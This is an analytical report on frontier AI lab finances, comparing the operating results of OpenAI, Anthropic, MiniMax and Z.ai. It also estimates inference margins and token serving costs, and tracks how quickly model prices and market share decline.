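OpenAI has not published its accounts. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from audited statements that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). The audit makes the totals dependable, but outsiders have only selected lines, without the full notes explaining what each includes.

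| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| Administration | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| **Operating result** | **−8.78** | **−20.92** |

OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% to 43%, and its total costs grew more slowly than revenue, to $34 billion. Research spending accounts for most of the loss, but without it the company would still have lost about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025, because gross profit did not cover marketing and administration.

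OpenAI's marketing spending matters for the argument that a lab could become profitable by leaving the race. To do that in 2025, OpenAI would have had to cut marketing as well as stop training new models, just as its ageing model was giving customers a reason to leave. The marketing cut was possible, since spending had grown fivefold in a year and some of it surely bought growth, but it would have been harder than stopping a training run.

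OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, half of OpenAI's total costs. These payments made up 81% of its cost of revenue and 55% of its research spending, and Zitron believes the research payments were most likely for training models. Dividing OpenAI's revenue by everything it paid Microsoft gives 0.76, a rough counterpart to Anthropic's compute efficiency. This ratio could be too low, because some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which is not a compute cost, or too high, because OpenAI also bought compute from other companies.

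In 2025, OpenAI received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, two of its largest shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists these dealings among the things the headline figures depend on. If all the payments counted as revenue, they made up 9% of OpenAI's revenue. The purchases may reflect real use, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers with no stake in the company.

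OpenAI's net loss, like Anthropic's, needs careful interpretation. The whole group lost $60.35 billion in 2025, but OpenAI attributed $21.82 billion of that to other owners, leaving the $38.53 billion reported in headlines. The $60.35 billion includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and of warrants (rights to buy shares). Zitron's headline says that losses grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the operating loss, which excludes that charge, grew 2.4-fold.

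### OpenAI in 2026

The only figures for 2026 are unaudited ones that OpenAI gave to investors and the press then reported. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Bloomberg credited the rise in revenue to new models, steep price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

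The adjusted loss excludes pay in shares. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, puts that pay at $2.6 billion for the third quarter. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Any other items OpenAI excludes would make the loss larger.

OpenAI's adjusted loss shrank from 150% to 109% of revenue but grew in dollars, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion. Each extra dollar of sales came with about $1.24 of extra cost. If that continued, OpenAI's margin would keep improving but never rise above minus 24%. Anthropic's adjusted costs, even with the expensive compute, rose by a little less than a dollar for each extra dollar of sales.

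One quarter is a short period to judge by. OpenAI may have spent heavily in the summer on models that will bring in revenue later. Its sales were also accelerating. By the end of September, revenue was running at about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year, compared with a monthly average of $3.3 billion for the quarter.

Annualised figures like that $50 billion deserve the least weight. Companies calculate them by taking revenue over a short recent period and assuming it will continue for a year, and no accounting standard fixes the method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion short of what OpenAI had told investors a month before.

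### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published unusually detailed accounts when they listed their shares. Their prospectuses contain the accountants' reports that Hong Kong's rules require and separate research compute from inference, which press reports on the American labs seldom do. Epoch AI collected the figures for the first nine months of 2025 at MiniMax and the first six months at Z.ai.

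MiniMax took in $53 million and spent $314 million, including $142 million on research compute, $48 million on staff and $38 million on inference. Z.ai took in $27 million and spent $312 million, including $183 million on research compute, $72 million on staff and $9 million on inference. These spending totals include share-based pay but exclude changes in the value of financial liabilities, which inflate Anthropic's net loss.

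If inference were the only direct cost, MiniMax's gross margin would be about 28% and Z.ai's about 67%. Actual margins must be lower, because companies have other direct costs, such as the engineers who install a system for a customer. Z.ai's margin is higher partly because it installs models on customers' own servers, where the customer pays for the computing, while MiniMax pays to run consumer apps for large numbers of people.

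Yet Z.ai's loss was far larger relative to its sales. It spent nearly $7 on research compute for every dollar of revenue, while MiniMax spent $2.70 and Anthropic spent about 90 cents in 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate. When revenue is small, even a high gross margin covers little of the cost of developing a model.

Even with no spending on research compute, MiniMax would have lost about $119 million and Z.ai about $102 million. These figures overstate the losses from the products alone, because they include the pay of researchers whom a lab would not need if it gave up research. Still, they make it hard to argue that training runs alone kept either company from making a profit. All these figures are for 2025, before the two labs raised new money through their listings.

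### Labs inside larger companies

SpaceX owns the data centres that its AI lab uses, so its accounts spread the cost of the chips over several years. Anthropic rents chips, and the rental cost counts against its operating result as it uses them. While a company is building its own data centres, its operating result therefore understates how much money it needs, and its cash spending overstates what its current models cost.

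SpaceX also earns rent. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reported in Your AI Reference (2026). At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

SpaceX earns this rent from a rival's success, so the rent can make its AI business look healthy even if its own model, Grok, sells poorly. Losing the contract would hurt the accounts without making Grok any worse. Because the AI business's overall profit or loss includes the rent, an investor judging SpaceX as a lab has to take out both the rent and the cost of the chips that earn it, then compare what remains with Grok's own sales.

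Google's accounts show even less. Its parent, Alphabet, reports results for Google Services (which includes search advertising and consumer subscriptions), Google Cloud, and a group of smaller ventures. Revenue from Gemini app subscriptions goes to Google Services, and revenue from businesses that use the model through an API goes to Google Cloud. Alphabet reports the cost of developing general AI models under a separate group-wide heading, together with other shared costs.

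Gemini may be most valuable to Google as a way to protect its search advertising, by keeping people from taking their questions to ChatGPT. Nobody pays for this use directly, and the accounts cannot show advertising revenue that Google would otherwise have lost. Google Cloud's sales also include what Anthropic pays to run Claude, so growth there may come from a competitor's model. Outside researchers cannot easily get the missing information by measuring chips. Epoch AI says it has no great estimate of how much compute each of the five best-equipped developers uses.

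### The accounts side by side

The table puts the four labs' figures on the same basis as far as possible. It counts share-based pay as a cost and leaves out changes in the value of convertible securities. OpenAI's compute ratio uses only its payments to Microsoft.

| | Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
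|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of figures | Filed, unaudited | Investor documents, unaudited | Audited, leaked | Prospectus | Prospectus |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $13.1 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total costs | $17.5 billion | about $23.5 billion | $34.0 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion | −$20.9 billion | −$261 million | −$285 million |
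| Operating margin | −3% | about −135% | −160% | about −490% | about −1,060% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.72 | not published | about 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Accounting choices explain little of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The most important difference is that Anthropic counts the full amount of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as Dina reports. This raises Anthropic's reported revenue and costs by the same amount, so its profit or loss in dollars does not change. The difference is also too small to explain OpenAI's low margin, because a $13.5 billion loss would be 3% of revenue only if OpenAI had more than $400 billion in quarterly sales.

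The choice of which costs to leave out has a larger effect on the published margins. Share-based pay and the donation charge account for the 18 points between Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% and its actual margin of −3%. For OpenAI, share-based pay alone changes the margin by 26 points. Comparing one lab's adjusted margin with the other's actual margin would therefore be misleading, although the ranking of the two labs does not change.

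Free use explains more of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs, which was about $6 billion in the third quarter. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of what free use cost OpenAI in 2025 works out at about $1 billion a quarter. If that cost grew as fast as OpenAI's revenue, which almost tripled over the year, it would now be nearly $3 billion a quarter, or about half of the difference. This is a guess, because cheaper inference may have held the cost down, and OpenAI may have raised it by allowing more free use.

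The other half of the gap in results is revenue, which differs mostly because the two companies have different customers. Anthropic sells chiefly to businesses that pay for every token. In the year to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, according to Rijo, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million. A year earlier, the number of $100,000 customers was 950, according to Tully. OpenAI built its business on consumers, most of whom use the free version, and only recently began to earn more than half of its revenue from businesses. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the business side had doubled in the third quarter.

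MiniMax and Z.ai differ from both mainly in size. In the periods shown, each spent less on research compute than Anthropic spends on all its compute in a week, but still more than it earned in sales. Their margins reflect the minimum cost of developing a competitive model more than the profit on each answer.

The large gap between the two American labs opened quickly. Over the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic took in 58 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, less than OpenAI's rough figure for that year. Within three quarters it was making an operating profit, mostly because its sales rose sharply and not because it cut spending. OpenAI's investors are betting that their company can do the same.

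## What outside estimates of margins show

Companies do not break down their accounts by model, so outsiders estimate what a model earned and what it cost to run. Some divide up a company's reported totals, while others start by calculating how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour.

### GPT-5's four months

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. To judge whether it paid for itself, Sevilla and colleagues counted everything OpenAI sold in that time, including older models such as GPT-4o, because the company doesn't report revenue by model. Monthly sales rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December, for a total of roughly $6 billion over GPT-5's four months.

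The cost estimates are based on press reports. OpenAI reportedly kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference, which implies an inference bill of $8.8 billion. The GPT-5 period brought in 47% of the year's revenue, so the estimate assigns it 47% of that bill, plus $0.2 billion for other equipment. Most staff pay was in stock. The estimate assigns 40% of staff pay to running products rather than to research, because about 40% of compute went to inference. For sales and marketing, it scales up a reported 2024 figure in line with revenue.

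| August–December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | −4 |
| **Gross profit** | **2** |
| Staff outside research | −1 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, offices and administration | −0.2 |

The gross margin comes to about 30%. Before research, the unrounded costs add up to $6.2 billion, slightly more than revenue, although the rounded figures seem to leave a small operating profit. To allow for uncertainty, Sevilla and colleagues repeated the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in 90% of the results. The operating margin before research had a median of −5% and a range of −30% to 10%.

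They then compared the gross profit with the cost of research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, two and a half times the $2 billion of gross profit it earned from all its products during GPT-5's tenure.

### How well the estimate holds up

The first version of the study, in January 2026, put the gross margin at about 50%. In March, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs by roughly $1 billion after hearing from people familiar with the matter. This lowered the estimated margin by about 20 percentage points, and the original figure now lies outside their 90% range. OpenAI's audited accounts for the full year show a gross margin of 43% and a loss before research of 13% of revenue. Both figures are within the revised ranges, but partly by luck, since the accounts show lower direct costs and much higher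 marketing costs than the study assumed.

The four-month research window is arbitrary and short, because work on GPT-5 began before o3 came out. A longer window would increase the loss. At the rate OpenAI was spending, $2 billion paid for about six weeks of research, so GPT-5 would have broken even only if OpenAI had developed it in that time. When Sevilla and colleagues added the next model, GPT-5.2, three months of its sales raised the total gross profit to about $4 billion, but its development raised the total cost to more than $7 billion.

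The result would reverse if more than about 60% of the research spending in the window was for GPT-6 and other future products, because GPT-5 would then have covered its own share. That is possible at a lab that uses most of its research computing for experiments. But GPT-5 also drew on research from before the window, which adds to its share of the costs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which effect is larger.

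Counting all products together distorts the result in both directions. The study credits GPT-5 with revenue from subscribers who would have stayed for GPT-4o, but leaves out GPT-4o's development cost. It also counts against GPT-5 the cost of Sora 2, a video app that brought in little revenue and that the study estimates cost roughly $250 million to run.

The cost of serving free users makes the largest difference to margin estimates. Counting only the $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on serving paying users would raise its 2025 gross margin to about 66%. That is close to the "compute margin" that OpenAI is said to use internally for its paying products. According to *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2026), by the research company FutureSearch, The Information has reported that this margin rose from 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. Free use is the likelier explanation for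 the gap between that 70% and Epoch AI's 30%. FutureSearch attributes the gap to newer models being less profitable than older ones, but the 30% covers both. The higher margin is the better guide to whether OpenAI gains from another paying customer, and the lower one is the better guide to how much money is left for research.

### What a token costs to produce

The engineering method avoids company accounts altogether and rests on one division:

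cost per million tokens = hourly price of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

The hourly price is easy to find, but the number of tokens depends on how the lab runs the model. Suppose a lab rents a server with eight chips for $24 an hour. Together, the chips have 1,200 gigabytes of memory and can read 40,000 gigabytes a second. The model's parameters take up 400 gigabytes. The server also stores a working record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which takes up 50 kilobytes per token, or 1 gigabyte for a 20,000-token conversation.

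At each step, the server writes one token for every conversation in a batch. It reads the parameters once for the whole batch but reads each conversation's cache separately. With 100 conversations of 20,000 tokens, it reads 500 gigabytes per step, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. That allows 80 steps a second, so the server writes 8,000 tokens a second, or 28.8 million an hour. Dividing $24 by 28.8 gives a cost of 83 cents per million tokens.

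| Conversations at once | Tokens in each | Share of the time in use | Millions of tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 100% | 28.8 | $0.83 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 100% | 3.5 | $6.83 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100% | 16.0 | $1.50 |
| 16 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1.9 | $12.50 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 40% | 11.5 | $2.08 |

The cost varies fifteenfold for the same model and rent. Larger batches are cheaper because more customers share each reading of the parameters, but each customer gets a slower answer. gu-log's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this trade-off as the main influence on the margins of companies that host models. Long conversations cost more because the server has more to read at each step and their caches fill the memory, which can hold only 16 conversations of a million tokens each.

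Utilisation, the share of its capacity that a lab uses, matters because the lab pays for idle capacity too. In 2024, FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI needed twice as much capacity for the busiest hours of the day as for an average hour, and a third more on top of that to leave room for three months of growth. That gives a utilisation of 1 ÷ (2 × 1.33), or 38%.

Software can matter even more. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), reports tests in which the same Nvidia chip running the same DeepSeek model produced about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second, depending on which software improvements the operator had installed. An outsider who misjudges a lab's software can therefore misestimate its costs by a factor of ten.

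Reading a prompt costs less than writing an answer because the chips can process many of the prompt's tokens together. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note from a financial data company, gives this as the reason Anthropic charges five times as much for written tokens as for read ones on its Opus models. Labs charge even less for text that the model has already read and kept in a cache. These discounts pull the average price far below the list price. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, but Nishball and colleagues estimate an average of 99 cents per million on agentic work, where the model carries out long tasks by itself. In their own use, the model reads about 300 tokens for each one it writes, and more than 90% of what it reads comes from the cache at 50 cents per million.

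Codesota (2026) ran 100,000 simulations with different assumptions about chips and utilisation, and four-fifths of them put the cost of written tokens between $1.17 and $4.73 per million. At a price of $25 per million, the margin on those tokens would be 81% to 95%. But written tokens bring in only about 8% of the revenue from workloads like SemiAnalysis's, so the overall margin depends mostly on the cost of reading prompts and storing caches.

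Engineering estimates are also hard to check. FutureSearch estimated that the gross margin on OpenAI's API was 75% in June 2024 and fell to 55% after a price cut that August. When it reviewed its work two years later, it found that OpenAI had never published a figure to compare with either estimate. It had also predicted that API revenue would keep falling, but revenue grew six- or sevenfold in a year.

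### DeepSeek's published day

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published usage and cost figures for one day. In the 24 hours from midday on 27 February 2025, its models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day.

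Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the prices DeepSeek used to calculate its theoretical revenue. They are the prices of R1, its more expensive model.

| | Billion tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from cache | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Read afresh | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Written | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| **Total** | **776** | | **$562,000** |

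The theoretical profit was 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue, which is how most companies state their margin. Real revenue was lower because many of the tokens came from V3, a cheaper model, people used the website and app for free, and customers paid less at night. DeepSeek did not publish its real revenue, but 16% of the theoretical figure would have covered the GPU rent.

DeepSeek also moved idle servers to research and training at night, which many hosts cannot do, so it did not count them as inference costs during those hours. A company with no other use for its servers would have had to pay for the daytime peak of 278 servers around the clock, raising the cost by about a fifth. The figures are nearly two years old, and models and chips have changed since, but they remain rare evidence from an operator that a large model could cost very little to serve.

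### The argument from open-weight prices

Prices for open-weight models offer more recent evidence. Anyone with the hardware can host such a model, so competition should push its price down to a little above the cost of serving it, since hosts can't lose money indefinitely.

In *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, Alderson applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6, using prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies sell access to models. Opus cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.45 and $2.25, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 cost $0.39 and $2.34. If Opus costs about as much to run as these models, Anthropic keeps around 90% of the list price.

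Goedecke argues in *AI inference is obviously profitable* that if OpenAI or Anthropic failed, whoever bought its models could keep selling them at a profit, because a company that only hosts models does not have to pay for training. On this view, if investors stopped funding the labs, the race to build new models would slow, but the existing ones would stay on the market.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that frontier models cost about as much to run as open ones, which is hard to check because the labs do not publish the size of their models. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. A frontier model that used 320 billion would need ten times as many calculations to read a prompt, and the tenfold difference in price might then reflect cost rather than margin.

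A direct calculation suggests there would still be a margin, at least on reading. A model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 320 billion parameters needs 6.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations to read a million tokens. At half its peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a chip would take 21 minutes, which costs 71 cents at $2 an hour. That is well below the $5 Anthropic charges per million tokens for text the model has not read before. The margin on writing is less certain because it depends on the batch size and the length of the conversations.

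Long conversations weaken the comparison further. Anthropic charges the same price per token for recent Opus models whether a conversation is a thousand tokens long or a million. In the worked example, the cost of writing rose from $0.83 to $12.50 per million tokens as conversations grew to a million tokens, which would cut the margin on a $25 price from 97% to 50%. A lab whose customers use the model for long coding sessions could earn much less than its list prices suggest.

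Some open-weight prices may also be below cost. Alderson's comparison used the Qwen price charged by Alibaba, which makes the model and may accept a loss to attract users to its cloud. DeepSeek introduced its price of 87 cents per million written tokens for V4-Pro as a 75% discount from $3.48, and other hosts were charging about $2.80 to $3.50, though Goedecke treats the discounted price as close to the cost of serving the model. PitchBook argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving, with private lenders covering the difference. Cheap loans could let many hosts charge less than cost at the same time, so their similar prices do not rule out a subsidy.

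Estimates of the hosts' own margins, however, suggest that they sell at a profit. According to gu-log, SemiAnalysis's model estimates hosts' average gross margin at around 60%, and Nishball and colleagues report that margins were widening at Fireworks, Baseten and Fal, three companies that host models. MiniMax and Z.ai also reported revenue well above inference costs in 2025, although a reader of Obsolete says both companies recorded part of those costs as marketing. At a 60% margin, Kimi K2.5 would cost its hosts about 90 cents per million written tokens, which would strengthen Alderson's case. On balance, the evidence supports a positive margin on API sales at list prices, but not a precise figure like 90%.

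### Subscriptions

None of this applies directly to flat-fee subscriptions. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis found in June 2026 that a customer who used every token allowed under a $200 ChatGPT plan would get up to $14,000 worth at API prices. The limit on Anthropic's $200 plan was about $8,000. The share of the allowance at which the lab breaks even is:

break-even use = monthly fee ÷ (full allowance at API prices × cost as a share of the API price)

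SemiAnalysis's break-even points correspond to a token cost of 25% of the API price. DSHR's Blog (2026) calls it implausible that the labs charge four times what tokens cost them. The table shows how much the estimates depend on that assumption.

| Cost as a share of the API price | Break-even use, Anthropic's $200 plan | Break-even use, OpenAI's $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 14% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.7% |
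| 50% | 5% | 2.9% |

Most people seem to use far less than their plans allow. Alderson cites Anthropic's own data, in which the average developer using its programming tool, Claude Code, used about $6 of tokens a day at API prices, or $180 a month. That is 2% of the allowance on the $200 plan, and at that level of use the plan would be profitable on every row of the table. On a $20 plan, the same developer would cost Anthropic $18 a month if Alderson's 10% is right, or $45 if SemiAnalysis's 25% is. But even on Alderson's figures, a heavy user who used $5,000 of tokens on the $200 plan would cost Anthropic $500.

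Reasoning models make flat fees riskier because they write far more tokens to answer the same question. Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* argues that this has raised the cost of inference even where token prices have fallen, and that monthly subscriptions cannot work for language models. FutureSearch concedes part of the point, saying its own model was too optimistic because it ignored the number of tokens per answer. Under per-token billing, however, the customer pays for the extra tokens, so the problem mainly affects subscriptions and free use.

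The labs have been moving business customers to that kind of billing. Willison reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that Anthropic changed its terms in November 2025, with existing customers switching at renewal, and that OpenAI tied the price of Codex, its coding tool, to token use in April 2026. Anthropic also depends less on subscriptions than OpenAI does, since customers spending $100,000 or more brought in 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Sacra.

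### Anthropic's margin in 2026

Estimates of Anthropic's margin have risen quickly but vary widely. Nishball and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that its gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70% since the start of the year. They attribute the rise to better software and newer chips, which made production cheaper, and to a shift in sales towards the more expensive Opus models. In July, SemiAnalysis put the margin on API sales alone at 85% or more, according to Fireside Alpha (2026). PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated a gross margin of only about 44% for the second quarter.

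Anthropic's later prospectus makes it possible to test these numbers. PitchBook's 44% margin on second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion would mean direct costs of $6.5 billion, but Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on all its compute, including research. The 44% figure can be right only if Anthropic had large direct costs besides compute, such as payments to cloud partners. If compute was the only direct cost, a 70% margin would mean that 62% of compute spending went to serving customers, which is plausible for a company whose sales had more than doubled in a quarter.

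The 85% estimate is also compatible with the filing. API sales made up more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so if they earned an 85% margin and subscriptions only broke even, the overall margin would be about 68%. But the two higher estimates are not independent of each other, since both come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its financial models to investors.

In an August 2026 podcast interview quoted by Tunguz, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. He said the company could spend all of the difference on training. At $50 million, the difference on each megawatt that serves customers would pay for two to four megawatts of training, compared with less than one at PitchBook's 44% margin.

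## How fast a model loses its market

A high margin on a model pays for its development only while customers keep buying it. It is easy to misjudge how long that lasts, because a model's "life" can mean the period when it is its maker's leading product, the longer period when customers still pay for it, or the period when later models draw on the research behind it.

### Three lifetimes

Tenure is the easiest to date. The table works it out from the release dates in a list of models kept by Epoch AI.

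| Model | Released | Successor | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 18 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 10 weeks |

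The length of a model's tenure depends on what counts as a new model. Sevilla and colleagues treat GPT-5.1, which came out in November, as an update of GPT-5, but they treat GPT-5.2 as a successor because it has a later knowledge cutoff and apparently a new architecture. If GPT-5.1 counted as a successor, GPT-5's tenure would be 14 weeks. Some of the Claude releases may likewise be updates of one underlying model, which would make that model's tenure longer than the table shows. Tenures have stayed short since. On 12 September 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported records set by GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in June, may have led OpenAI's range for only about three months.

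A rival can overtake a model before its maker replaces it. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed OpenAI's GPT-5 within three months, though the release dates are slightly further apart than that. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of ability), but their margins of error overlap. Gemini 3 Pro then kept its lead for 23 days, until GPT-5.2 drew level. OpenAI did not immediately lose its market, though, since its monthly sales were far higher in December than in July.

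A model's selling life is longer. It is also harder to measure, because a model can stay on sale long after most customers have left. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and was still selling it alongside GPT-5 at the end of 2025, 19 months later. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on how businesses buy language models, found that makers withdraw fewer old models than one might expect. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, launched in February 2025, was among the most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter that spring but had a negligible share by December. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up better and was still substantial after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet in May.

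The research behind a model can stay useful for years. OpenAI first showed o3 in December 2024 and later drew on it for GPT-5. If the research also fed into GPT-6, it was still useful to OpenAI 21 months after the company first showed o3.

The research behind o1 also helped OpenAI's rivals. The model had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reasoning models grew from almost none of the platform's use in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. The three most used were Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's xAI, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The idea remained in use after o1, but much of the revenue from it went to companies that had not paid for the original research.

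### The falling price of a fixed capability

A model's advantage also shrinks while it is on sale, because other companies learn to offer the same ability for less. Measuring this takes some care. A price per token is misleading on its own, since a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to solve the same problem. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmarks:

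benchmark price = tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written

They combined Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider each time. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to the rest:

log(benchmark price) = a + b × score + c × time

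The equation uses a transformed score to account for the upper limit of 100%. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time at a constant score. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The result for software engineering was similar but was based on only 21 prices.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates were much higher. It found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and fell fastest in the final year of its data. Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is lower because they counted tokens, used a larger sample and started at a later date, which leaves out the rapid early price cuts.

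Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. That is about a ninefold drop in tokens, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. The newest estimate, by Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI in September 2026, is higher, at 13-fold over the previous year.

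At these rates, the market price of GPT-5-level performance would have fallen by 40% to 60% during the model's 18-week tenure. The fall may have been steeper, because prices drop fastest for the most advanced abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Benchmarks may overstate these declines, however, if cheap models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

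A lab can keep its margin as prices fall, because its own costs fall too. To separate the causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay near cost. After allowing for cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better methods. Competition between the makers of closed models had a smaller effect. Even with a constant 60% margin, a lab whose price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens earns 60 cents per million instead of $6, and would have to sell ten times as many tokens to cover the same development cost.

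### Why the average price holds up

Buyers on OpenRouter paid about as much per token at the end of 2025 as at the start, even though each ability became far cheaper. Demirer and colleagues put the average price at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. By contrast, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold over a two-year period ending in 2025.

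Buyers kept moving to better models in 2025. On a capability scale from 0 to 1, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. Labs encourage this by launching each new version at about its predecessor's price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. They seldom cut the old version's price, so an old closed model usually loses its customers while its list price stays the same. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

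Suppose a lab sells a model at $10 per million tokens, and a year later competitors offer the same ability for $1. By then the lab also sells a better model at $10. If it cuts the old model's price to $1 and the new model accounts for 90% of the tokens it sells, its average price is $9.10. Without the new model, it would have to sell everything at around $1. A stable average price therefore doesn't measure how long any one model holds its value, and the lab can maintain that average only by continuing to pay for development.

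Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines than the benchmark studies. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fell about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Du tracked the price of each category, and what counts as mid-range improves every year, so these prices fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of capability, much as the price of a mid-range laptop falls more slowly than the price of a given amount of computing.

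*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that the flat average is based on list prices, and customers may pay less. Discounts for cached text have become common, so the average price customers actually pay has probably fallen somewhat. But a customer's total bill can rise even while the price per token stays flat. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the latest frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and wrote more.

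### How quickly users switch

OpenRouter lets developers reach hundreds of models through a single connection, which makes switching easy. Demirer and colleagues scraped its public usage figures for 2025. None of the ten leading models in December had been released by February. Those ten had about 30% of all tokens in September and about 60% in December.

Suppliers gained and lost market share almost as quickly. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's reached just over 40% around the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August.

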